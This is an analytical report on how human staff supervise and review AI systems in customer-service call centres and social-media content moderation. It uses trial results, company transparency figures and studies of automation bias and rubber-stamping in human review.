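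More recent papers examine other ways of combining agents with AI. *Reactive Oversight vs. Informed Reliance* (Lin, Lan and Fu, 2025) uses a field experiment on a large e-commerce platform to compare the two arrangements in its title. Informed reliance produced better service, especially on complex questions and before a sale. Language models judged the quality, so the result doesn't establish that customers were happier. *When AI Decides* (Fang, Yuan and Zhang) reports a trial with nearly a million customers. It compared the ordinary returns process with an AI that offered partial refunds and let customers keep the goods, so it concerns what an AI can decide more than how a person takes over from it.

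Alibaba has also tested a design that needs no takeover. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a human agent ran the whole chat while an AI suggested a diagnosis and a solution, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Chats became faster and average ratings rose, but customers came back with the same problem about as often as before. An agent who runs the whole chat has nothing to catch up on, which fits what Endsley and Kiris found about control.

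That design has its own drawback. Agents whose ratings had been in the top fifth before the trial got worse ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers came back for help. These agents also spent more time away from the chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. An agent who is in charge throughout a conversation can still stop following it if the tool makes it easy to attend to something else.

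AI suggestions may also help less when an earlier failure has annoyed the customer. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes an experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas on AI help for human chat agents. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the experiment, the help improved speed and customer sentiment in some chats but worked poorly when the agent had to recover from a previous service failure.

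### Specialists or mixed roles

A company that keeps the takeover design has to decide who takes over. It can appoint specialists who only supervise the AI or, as Alibaba did, have the same people supervise the AI and handle full cases.

Specialists might notice trouble sooner because they have no customers of their own to distract them. Wang and colleagues expect them to step in earlier and more willingly. The drawback is that they would deal with frustrated customers far more often. At Alibaba's rates, a specialist who supervised 100 AI chats a day would take 65 of them over from the AI, and in about nine the customer would already be frustrated enough to trigger an alert. Workers in the trial met about three such customers in 17 days. Lu asks who would want to deal with negative emotions all the time, and suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for those who do. Specialists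 may also gradually become less familiar with ordinary cases, which is part of the wider question of whether reserve staff keep their skills.

Workers who handle their own chats while overseeing the AI's keep practising on full cases, and they can give more attention to customers whose problems are ineligible for the AI. But a worker who is busy with a customer can easily miss the early signs that an AI chat is going wrong. Alibaba's pay rule also gave workers less reason to watch the AI chats, since only their own chats earned the quality bonus.

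The experiment doesn't show whether specialists would do better than workers in mixed roles, because every worker in the treatment group had a mixed role, so the case for specialists is a prediction. A company with few AI chats has little reason to try specialists, since they wouldn't have enough chats to supervise to fill a shift. In the trial, each worker supervised only 38 AI chats in 17 days. As the AI's share of chats grows, short rotations could give a company most of the specialists' attentiveness without leaving anyone with angry customers all week. The cheapest first step is to pay workers for quality on the chats they take over from the AI.

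Some suppliers sell software for the specialist role. ASAPP's *Human-in-the-Loop Agent (HILA)* describes a person who supports several AI voice calls at once. The AI can ask this person to help, approve something or complete a task, and it can also hand the customer over to a live agent. When the AI only asks for help, this person doesn't have to repair the relationship with the customer. But someone who joins to answer one question knows even less about the call than someone who takes it over, and may have to trust the AI's summary of the problem.

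### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Reports of companies that replaced people with AI and then brought them back often mention Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later. Klarna's own figures do not support one such report, in which Tuck School of Business writes that the company replaced most of its customer service representatives in 2024 and ended up scaling down its AI.

Klarna did change course on customers' access to people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost-cutting had gone too far, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* quotes the interview, in which he linked the focus on cost to "lower quality" and promised that "there will be always a human if you want".

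The new staff were not meant to replace the AI. Siemiatkowski hoped that remote workers who choose their own hours would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced human agents Klarna was still using. Fortune (2025) also reported that the pilot began with two people.

Meanwhile, the AI's role grew. Klarna credited its assistant with the work of 700 agents in 2024, and by early 2026 the figure was more than 850, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. By Klarna's figures, reported in Customer Experience Dive, customer service costs fell from $0.32 per transaction in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025, while satisfaction stayed steady. In its results for the end of 2025, Klarna put its total headcount 49% lower than three years earlier. That number covers the whole company, so we can't tell from it how many people answer customers. By these accounts, Klarna made its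 human fallback easier to reach while it automated more.

Gergely Orosz, a technology writer quoted by Fortune, tested Klarna's bot early on and found it underwhelming because it recited the documentation and then quickly passed the conversation to a person. He called it "a filter to get to customer support". For a customer with an unusual problem, a bot that hands over quickly may be better than one that continues for seven exchanges.

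Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, misjudged how many staff it needed. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to triage incoming calls. It reversed the decision in August (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). Staff could keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave with a payment.

In a statement reported in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank said that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant after all. It did not say that the bot had failed. The Finance Sector Union, which took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, said that calls were increasing, that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, and that management admitted it had not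 properly considered that the increase would last for months.

Commonwealth Bank had said that the bot cut calls by 2,000 a week, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. Staff could still have had more calls to answer than before, for example if the bot took 2,000 calls but customers made 3,000 more.

Even without that growth, the reduction of 2,000 calls a week that the bank claimed for the bot was too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. It comes to about 44 calls a week for each person, which would fill a 38-hour week only if each call lasted more than 50 minutes. The bank may have had other reasons to think it needed fewer staff.

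Commonwealth Bank continued to use AI afterwards. According to *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026), by July 2026 the bank had rolled out a customer service platform, built with Microsoft, that handles more than two million voice and message conversations a month. The bank reports that the platform already resolves more enquiries from start to finish.

### The calls that remain

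When an AI takes the simple calls, the calls left for staff are harder on average, even if no single call has changed. Suppose a call centre receives 60 simple calls that take 4 minutes each and 40 difficult ones that take 12. Staff spend 720 minutes on them, an average of 7.2 minutes per call. If the AI takes all the simple calls, 480 minutes of work remain, and the average rises to 12 minutes.

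In this example, the AI has removed 60% of the calls but only a third of the work. A manager who cut staff by 60% would have 288 minutes of labour for 480 minutes of calls. Customers would wait longer and be angrier by the time somebody answered, which would make the remaining calls even harder. A company can avoid this by basing staffing on minutes of work instead of the number of calls the AI has taken.

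The remaining work may also be more draining. An agent who used to handle a balance check between two disputes now goes straight from one dispute to the next. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found that customers' negative emotions add to agents' workload and that the mood of a chat can keep getting worse once it becomes negative. Lu's concern about morale also suggests that the work is more draining, though it is an expert's opinion and not a measurement.

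The Alibaba trial offers mild evidence against the worry. Workers who gave up their standard chats to the AI served their remaining customers slightly faster and got better ratings from them. But the AI took only a small part of their work, for 17 days, which is very different from taking all of an agent's simple calls. The researchers also measured only the chats, not exhaustion or resignations.

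The effect also depends on which part of the job the AI takes. Voice AI at Taco Bell takes over the headset work, which is hard, but a call centre that automates balance enquiries removes the easy work. The call centre could measure the effect on its staff by introducing the AI to some teams before others and comparing sick leave, resignations and the length of difficult calls late in a shift.

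## Human review in content moderation

Large social media platforms handle far more cases than call centres, and human reviewers often see a case only after the AI has acted. Automated systems now make more than nine in ten of TikTok's removals in the EU without human review. Whether anyone corrects a mistake depends largely on whether a user complains.

### From upload to dispute

TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023*, published under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), describes the stages a video goes through in moderation. TikTok now automates much more of the process, but the stages are still a good example of how a large platform moderates content.

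Suppose a user in Slovakia uploads a video that criticises an extremist group and shows a few seconds of the group's propaganda. Only the uploader can see the video until the automated checks finish.

One automated check compares the video's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with the hashes of videos that TikTok or an outside partner has already identified as violations. This finds copies and near copies with little computation. However, it repeats any mistake in the original decision, and it can't distinguish someone who posts propaganda to spread it from someone who posts it to condemn it.

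Other programs examine the images, sound and text for signs of a violation, such as an extremist group's logo. TikTok automatically removes a video if the violation is clear and sends it to a moderator if the violation is uncertain. The wait for review depends on the queue, so the queue models discussed earlier admit fewer posts to it at busy times.

A video that passes these checks goes public, but moderators may still review it later if a viewer reports it. They also check videos that reach certain numbers of views, since a mistake does more harm when the audience is larger.

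If TikTok removes the video, the uploader receives a notice and can appeal. According to TikTok, appeals "may be sent to moderators", so an appeal does not guarantee a human decision. An uploader who loses the appeal can go to an out-of-court dispute body, an independent organisation that reviews platforms' decisions under the DSA but cannot issue binding ones.

### More automation and fewer moderators

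The trade publication Social Media Today reported TikTok's EU figures for the second half of 2025 and later those for the first half of 2026. The table shows them alongside the figures in TikTok's 2023 report.

| Period | Removals | Share automated | Moderators for the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2023 | 12.8 million | 49% | 6,287 |
| July to December 2025 | about 112 million | 93.8% | 3,674 |
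| January to June 2026 | about 104 million | 94.1% | 3,738 |

The first row covers three months, and the others cover six. Global Dating Insights noted that the late 2025 total was the first to include comments. Comments are short and numerous, so adding them may have raised both the total and the automated share.

TikTok's moderation workforce for the EU has shrunk by 41% since October 2024, when it had 6,354 moderators. The cuts came before 2026, and TikTok added 64 moderators in the first half of that year.

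Having fewer moderators does not necessarily leave each one with more work. TikTok's human moderators made about 2.2 million removals a month in late 2023, or 345 each, and about 1.2 million a month in late 2025, or 315 each. But these figures exclude appeals and reviews that leave the post up, and TikTok could have more of those now. *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, a reply to a member of the European Parliament who had asked about TikTok, says that the DSA sets no specific rules on how many moderators a platform needs.

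TikTok stated that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions in late 2025 were "confirmed as correct". Its systems made about 105 million of 112 million removals (93.8%) without human review. If the remaining 2.4% of automated decisions were wrong, there were about 2.5 million wrong removals in six months, or nearly 14,000 a day. At the same error rate, the first half of 2026 would add another 2.3 million.

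### How TikTok measures a correct decision

The meaning of the 97.6% depends on who confirmed the decisions and how, and TikTok's method has changed over the years.

TikTok's *DSA Transparency report September 2023* gives an error rate of about 6% for removals, based on the posts that TikTok reinstated after an appeal. The rate was 1.4% a quarter later, but by then TikTok was also counting restrictions, such as keeping a video out of the recommended feed. It made about 61 million restrictions and 13 million removals that quarter, so the larger denominator probably explains most of the drop.

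At the time, TikTok defined accuracy as the share of decisions "upheld or maintained". Decisions that nobody appealed almost certainly counted as maintained. TikTok received 1.6 million appeals from uploaders and advertisers that quarter and reversed 945,095 decisions, so an error rate based only on appealed decisions could hardly have been as low as 1.4%.

TikTok's February 2025 report, *Digital Services Act* (2025), gave an accuracy of 99.1% for the second half of 2024, and its August report of the same name gave 99.2% for the first half of 2025. The next figure was 97.6%, which implies an error rate three times as high. That figure was the first reported under a common EU template and the first to cover a total that included comments, so the drop does not show that the system got worse.

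The template includes three measures. Precision is the share of a system's removed posts that broke the rules, recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that it caught, and accuracy is the share of all its decisions that were right. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) lists TikTok's precision as 97.6%, its recall as 93.8% and its accuracy as 91.8%. "Confirmed as correct" therefore refers to precision.

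The template comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). The regulation requires platforms to describe how they calculate these measures but does not prescribe how to determine whether a decision was correct. One platform could have experts re-examine a random sample of removals. Another could count every removal as correct unless a user won an appeal, which would give a higher accuracy figure for the same system. If TikTok still treats unchallenged decisions as correct, the 2.5 million figure is a minimum.

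TikTok's worldwide figures also suggest that the true error rate could be higher. The company removed 175.3 million videos in three months and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%, according to a TikTok release reproduced in Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is twice the EU error rate, although it covers only videos and includes removals by people.

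### A recall figure that leaves out the missed posts

TikTok's recall and the share of its removals that were automated are both 93.8%. This is probably because TikTok calculated recall as the share of removed violations that its automated systems handled, not the share of all violations on the platform that they caught.

The arithmetic supports the reading that the three measures cover only posts that TikTok acted on. The measures are consistent with one another only if harmless posts that the system correctly left up make up about 1% of the cases counted, or at most 3% after allowing for rounding. In a count of all posts, these harmless ones would be by far the largest group, because TikTok removes only about 0.5% of the videos uploaded worldwide. If the measures do cover only posts that TikTok acted on, they are unaffected by threats that neither a program nor a person noticed.

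Facebook seems to have used a different method. Its accuracy rounds to 100%, its precision is 96% and its recall is only 52%. These figures are compatible if Facebook included harmless posts when it calculated accuracy. If 10 posts in 100,000 break the rules and the system catches five, it misses half the violations but is still right about more than 99.99% of posts. Facebook's 52% may be more informative than TikTok's 93.8%, even though it is much lower.

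YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements. With such a wide range, it is unlikely that the platforms measured the same thing, so ranking them by recall would reveal very little about their moderation.

The platforms' other data have problems too. *Trading nuance for scale*, an article in Internet Policy Review, explains that platforms must also give a reason for each decision and that these statements go into a public EU database. Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' own reports for late 2025. TikTok's report listed 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its own rules, but the database contained 169 million. YouTube's report listed 30 million such actions on users' content, but the database contained 170,000. Meta reported extensive automation on Facebook and Instagram but marked no decisions in the database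 as fully automated.

The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents the common format as a way to find such mismatches, and it did help find them. TikTok's automated share is also fairly consistent with the database, where 91% of its entries were fully automated. The error rate is the weak point because outsiders cannot check it against the database, which contains no posts.

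### Meta's new boundary

In March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced a larger role for AI in content moderation. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would use large language models to find and remove violations and would rely less on moderators from firms such as Accenture.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) sets out the test for the change. Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and moves to "AI-first enforcement" only when the model has consistently beaten the existing systems in all its tests. It gives three early results:

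- One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught.
- Another found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- User reports of accounts impersonating well-known people fell by 80%.

These are substantial gains, and language models are much better than older classifiers at using context. But Meta chose the examples and gave no starting error rates, so a 60% reduction could mean a fall from 10 mistakes in 100 to four, or from one in 100 to 0.4. A model can also outperform people on every test and still do worse than they do on a kind of post that no test measures separately, such as sarcasm in a regional dialect.

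heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* summarises a Financial Times report that Meta had already replaced half of all requests for human review with language models. AI was to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026. In Meta's internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations.

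If human reviewers got 10 decisions in 100 wrong, 13% fewer errors would mean 8.7 wrong. That is a modest improvement, but a model is also much cheaper, so Meta would have a reason to switch even if the two were equally accurate. The newspaper's informants said the main aim was to help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta denies this, and also rejects complaints from some employees that the change was too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that Meta had too few measures of how well the models performed.

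The models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. As models take over more of the reviewing, reviewers make fewer new decisions for the models to learn from. Meta could make up for this with labels from an audit sample.

People still make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account, and they handle legally required reports to the police. They also write the rules and evaluate the models.

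Whether a person makes the decision depends more on the stakes than on the model's confidence. Even when the model has high confidence that an account deserves a ban, a person decides the appeal, because someone who loses an account can also lose years of photographs or their income. Call centres kept medical questions away from the AI for the same reason. TikTok's check on popular videos is also based on stakes.

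As Meta describes it, a person reviews the case when the account's owner appeals. The AI may disable the account before then, so an owner who doesn't appeal may never have a person look at the case. Requiring a person's approval before each ban would protect those owners too, but it would leave some scammers active for longer.

### An appeal as a second handoff

Moderation systems first hand a case to a human reviewer when the classifier is unsure. A user can trigger a second handoff by appealing. Appeals can give reviewers cases in which the classifier was confident but wrong, which a system that sends them only uncertain cases would miss. But appeals work far better for wrongful removals than for posts that a platform wrongly left up, as TikTok's figures for late 2023 show.

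| Who appealed | Appeals | Decisions TikTok changed |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaders and advertisers | 1,588,819 | 945,095 |
| Users who had reported a post | 221,090 | 12,976 |

About 59% of appeals from uploaders and advertisers succeeded, compared with about 6% of appeals from users who had reported something. These rates are approximate because some of the changed decisions came from appeals in the previous quarter. Appeals led TikTok to restore 73 items for each one it took down.

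That doesn't mean wrong removals were 73 times as common, because platforms tell uploaders when they remove a post, whereas a reader who sees a threat has to report it and then appeal if the platform rejects the report. A threat that circulates only among people who approve of it may never be reported.

The imbalance can also mislead the platform. If it adjusts its thresholds to reduce the number of successful appeals, nearly all the evidence will favor removing less. That may be right, but if the platform is also missing a lot of content it should remove, appeals could not show this.

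The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that, across all platforms, users appealed against 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them.

### Why appealed cases are not a random sample

A platform can have an accuracy of 97.6% and still reverse 30% or 59% of the decisions that users appeal, if users appeal wrong removals more often than correct ones. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and 240 of the removals are wrong, which gives an accuracy of 97.6%. Half of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and so do 1% of the others. The platform then receives 120 justified appeals and 98 unjustified ones, and a perfect reviewer would reverse 55% of the appealed decisions. Nobody would look again at the other 120 wrong removals.

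The reversal rate also changes with users' behaviour. If a new button made appealing easier and 3% of authors without a valid complaint used it, the rate would fall to 29%, with no change in the quality of moderation.

Cases that go to outside bodies have passed through even more filters. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body certified under the DSA, judges whether platforms followed their own rules. In the year to March 2026, it ruled against the platforms in 59% of the 2,907 cases in which it could examine the content (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

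| Type of dispute | Cases in which the centre saw the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removed posts | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Posts left up | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended accounts | fewer than 150 | 35% |

In another 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Counting those as overturned would raise the overturn rate to 88%, but a default decision is not evidence that the platform was wrong.

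The outside body received far more disputes about posts left up than about removals, the reverse of TikTok's own appeals. Organisations that look for violations submitted many of the disputes. Three groups that campaign against hatred or work on online safety and media diversity accounted for more than 1,000 of the cases, and the body overturned the platforms' decisions in 68% of these.

Such groups know the rules and pick cases they expect to win, so the 63% can't be the share of all reported posts that platforms wrongly leave up. The rate also reflects the mix of topics. About two thirds of the decisions on posts left up concerned hate speech, and the centre overturned 70% of the hate speech decisions. For all other topics, the rate was about 47%, lower than the rate for removals.

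The cases are still good evidence that clear violations get past moderation. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, the organisation Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes over racist posts on Instagram, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. Meta's rules explicitly forbid such comparisons. The centre had examined 20 of the posts by the time of its report and overturned Meta's decision on all of them.

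A platform can report a low error rate and still miss violations. In late 2023, TikTok reported a 0.4% error rate for its automated decisions in Slovakia, the lowest for any EU country. In later disputes that digiQ, a Slovak online safety group, brought against several platforms, the centre overturned 84% of the decisions to leave posts up. The figures come from different periods, but both could be right even for the same month, because TikTok's error rate covered only posts it had acted on.

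Earlier results from outside bodies were similar. TikTok reported that these bodies closed 59 disputes in late 2024, ruling against it in 17 and for it in 13. The other 29 ended without a formal decision. TikTok lost 57% of the decided cases, or 29% of all those closed. In the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission, outside bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

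Winning a dispute often changes little for the user. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide, and platforms are free to ignore its decisions. RTÉ reported that by August 2025 Meta had implemented around 100 of the centre's rulings against it, about half of those it had responded to. Of the more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' disputes, the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

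The check is weakest on account suspensions, even though Meta has people decide the final appeal because so much is at stake. The centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them. Some platforms told the centre they could not find the content. As a result, outsiders have almost no evidence of how well Meta's reviewers decide these appeals.

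### Free expression, scale and moderators' welfare

The civil-liberties objection to automated removal is that it restricts people's speech before anyone has considered what they meant. Satire, quotation and slang are the usual examples, and heise online notes that Meta's older tools sometimes struggled with satire and changes in everyday language. Appeals Centre Europe has seen platforms wrongly remove health information and legitimate political speech. It adds that a ban can cut people off from friends and income.

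Appeals only partly answer this objection, because the wronged user has to do the work and the decision often comes too late. Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude although the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The photographer disputed the removal in December 2025, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. A three-month delay is a nuisance for a portfolio, but it could be as bad as a permanent ban for a post about an election.

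Platforms reply that they could not moderate at all without automation. People cannot watch every upload, and a program can stop a video before anyone sees it. Meta also argues that its new systems apply the rules more consistently and cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. Without AI, posts in less widely spoken languages may not be reviewed at all.

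Scale is a strong argument for automated detection but a weaker one against requiring human approval of removals. Spending one minute on each of the 112 million removals in late 2025 would take about 1.9 million hours, or roughly 2,000 moderators working 35 hours a week. That number is feasible, since TikTok has nearly twice as many moderators for the EU, although they also have other work and many would probably start approving removals without properly checking them.

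A model's consistency can make its mistakes more harmful but also easier to correct. Ten moderators will interpret a dialect phrase in different ways, and some will get it right. A single model may misread the phrase and remove it every time, so that everyone who uses it loses posts. But once the platform finds the mistake, it can correct it everywhere at once, which is much harder with thousands of moderators.

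Automation also protects moderators. TikTok says automation reduces the number of distressing videos they have to watch, and the company gives them tools to blur, mute or remove the colour from the rest. In the call centre, by contrast, the AI handles the easy calls and leaves the draining ones to staff. The most clear-cut violations in moderation are often the most horrible, so requiring human approval for every removal would make moderators watch many of those videos.

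A random audit would expose far fewer people to the removed content. To estimate an error rate of 2.4% within 0.2 percentage points, a platform would need to check about 22,500 automated removals. At a minute each, that would take 375 hours, plus time for second opinions on disputed cases. If the auditors did not know which removals users had appealed, the result would also cover users who never appealed.

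Reviewing posts that stay up requires a different sample, because violations among them are rare and most posts have few viewers. The EU template already calls for a measure of exposure, such as the percentage of all views that go to violating content. A platform can estimate this by having people review a random sample of posts, weighted by views, whether or not a classifier or a user has flagged them. A moderator might then see a racist comment that thousands of people saw and nobody reported.

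## When human review becomes automatic approval

If a platform required a moderator to approve every automated removal, it would have a record of a human decision for each one, but the record wouldn't show whether the moderator had read the post.

Rubber-stamping is approval without an examination that could change the outcome. The test is what the reviewer would have done if the machine had been wrong. A moderator who approves a removal without reading the post has rubber-stamped it, even if the post did break the rules, while one who reads the post, thinks about it and wrongly approves the removal has made an ordinary mistake.

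### Bias, inattention and justified trust

Automation bias can affect even people who examine a case closely. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into commission errors (following wrong advice) and omission errors (missing what the machine did not flag). Suppose a moderator studies a post for a full minute and reads an ambiguous slang word as an insult because the system labeled the post "hate speech". That moderator is biased but isn't rubber-stamping. Hiding the label would help, but extra time might not.

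*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists complacency as a separate problem. People stop paying close attention to a machine that has worked well for a long time, often while believing they are still checking it. Complacency can lead to rubber-stamping, but so can a lack of time. A reviewer who has five seconds for a long complaint may be fully alert and still unable to examine it.

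Agreeing with the machine can also be right. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which one group followed an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, although the participants knew it was 85% accurate. The answers they substituted were right only about 25% of the time. Telling people to be more independent would have made such results worse.

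Even when reviewers are right to defer to the machine, their review adds nothing. If the machine is better than the available reviewers on every case of some type, the organisation should let it decide those cases, unless the law requires a person to be involved.

### Why agreement rates can't detect it

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, 50 of them wrong, and three people each review all 1,000. Ana approves everything. Ben catches 30 of the errors but also overturns 29 correct decisions. Cleo overturns 59 decisions at random.

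| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Override rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0% | 95.0% |
| Ben | 30 | 29 | 5.9% | 95.1% |
| Cleo | about 3 | about 56 | 5.9% | about 89.7% |

A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell Ben from Cleo. Their final accuracy differs, but the manager can't calculate it without the right answers. Even with those answers, Ben looks hardly better than Ana, who did no work.

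A high approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping either, because a perfect reviewer would have approved 95% of these decisions. Long runs of approvals are just as ambiguous. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of approving all of any given 100 consecutive decisions.

Whether Ben's work is worth paying for depends on what the errors cost. Suppose the machine left up all 1,000 posts and, as in the earlier example, leaving up a violation costs 10 units, removing a harmless post costs 5 and a review costs 0.5. Ben reduces the loss from 500 units to 345, but his 1,000 reviews cost 500. The platform would do better to send him only the posts most likely to break the rules.

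Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates a reviewer's skill from the reviewer's readiness to object. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies it to language models that check recommendations, explains the two quantities simply. Sensitivity, written d′, is how different flawed and sound work look to the overseer. The criterion, written c, is where the overseer draws the line between them. The usual formulas are

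d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)],

where H is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer overturns and F is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. A higher c means that the reviewer needs more evidence before objecting.

Ben overturns 60% of the wrong decisions and 3.1% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of 2.13 and a c of 0.81. Cleo overturns 5.9% of each kind, so her d′ is zero. Neither number can be calculated for Ana. She might be unable to recognise an error, in which case training could help. Or she might recognise most errors if she looked, in which case she needs more time or a reason to look.

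*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the same theory to the design of decision aids and warns that two designs with equal overall performance can lead people to make different patterns of errors. A manager who compares review screens only by accuracy would miss this difference.

Calculating H and F requires cases with known answers, which an organisation can plant in the ordinary queue. If it plants 20 wrong decisions, Ben will catch at least eight about 98% of the time, Cleo will catch four or more only about 3% of the time, and Ana will catch none. The organisation must also plant correct decisions, because a reviewer who overturned everything would catch every planted error.

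A large study of programmers illustrates how little approval rates establish without such a test. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Meanwhile, the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell.

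Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers got used to approving, because those who approved more also commented less. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. The time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes waiting in the queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. If the projects had planted a few known defects early and late in the period, the researchers could have distinguished between the two explanations.

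### What reviewers do when the machine is wrong

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each paired with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves so they could control the errors.

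Beck and colleagues varied three things at random. The first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others. Some workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. Some could earn a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth. The researchers then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which contained an error.

Workers who had to supply the correct figure rejected fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher in the raw results (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the workers' characteristics. The extra typing seems to have made workers less willing to reject figures without making them much better or worse at recognising errors.

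Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three figures had a clear effect. Beck and colleagues suggest that workers may already have been doing their best. Ten tables are too few to show what happens to attention after thousands of cases.

Workers who disliked AI and automation were more accurate than those who liked them, mainly because they let fewer errors through. This doesn't show that a company should staff its review team with sceptics, because four of the seven figures were wrong, so suspicion was usually right. If a machine is wrong 5% of the time, there are 19 correct decisions that a suspicious reviewer might wrongly reject for every error they might catch.

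How often workers caught errors depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of errors that broke the reporting rules. The same review can therefore catch most errors of one kind and miss most of another, so planted cases need to include each kind that matters.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined how people miss errors despite checking. They asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that passed the automated checks. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results.

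In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the task's example might not expose the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see it at once, because the balance should be zero but wouldn't be.

Participants relied on the compulsory check alone in only six of the 43 misses, the closest thing in the experiment to rubber-stamping. In another 23, they did something too general to reveal the defect, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five they looked into the wrong risk, in five more they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

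Most of the misses therefore came from poor checks rather than a lack of checking. The proportion could be different at work, because these participants wore eye-tracking glasses and knew researchers were recording them.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. But these ratings were most informative when the researchers compared them with the same person's usual level, so they would not be much use for ranking reviewers.

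Professional moderators did better with imperfect labels. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 moderators from Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each. Each moderator saw 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the offending words marked. In each set, a tenth of the posts broke no rule, and another tenth broke a rule but came with the wrong explanation.

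The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, even on the harmless posts and those with wrong explanations, though the result doesn't rule out a small effect. In a survey afterwards, 80% of the moderators said they looked at the general rule only when in doubt, and 12% said they ignored it. Moderators in all three conditions knew that somebody had reported the post as potentially harmful, so the comparison can't show whether this influenced them.

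The study also provides a rare measurement of review times. Moderators averaged 18.14 seconds per post, ranging from 6.58 seconds for the fastest to 45.03 for the slowest. Without explanations, individual moderators' accuracy ranged from 73% to 92%. An 18-second review can thus be a real one when the text is short and the reviewer knows the rules well. The same time would be far too short for a file of several pages, so a manager has to compare review times with the time needed to read the material.

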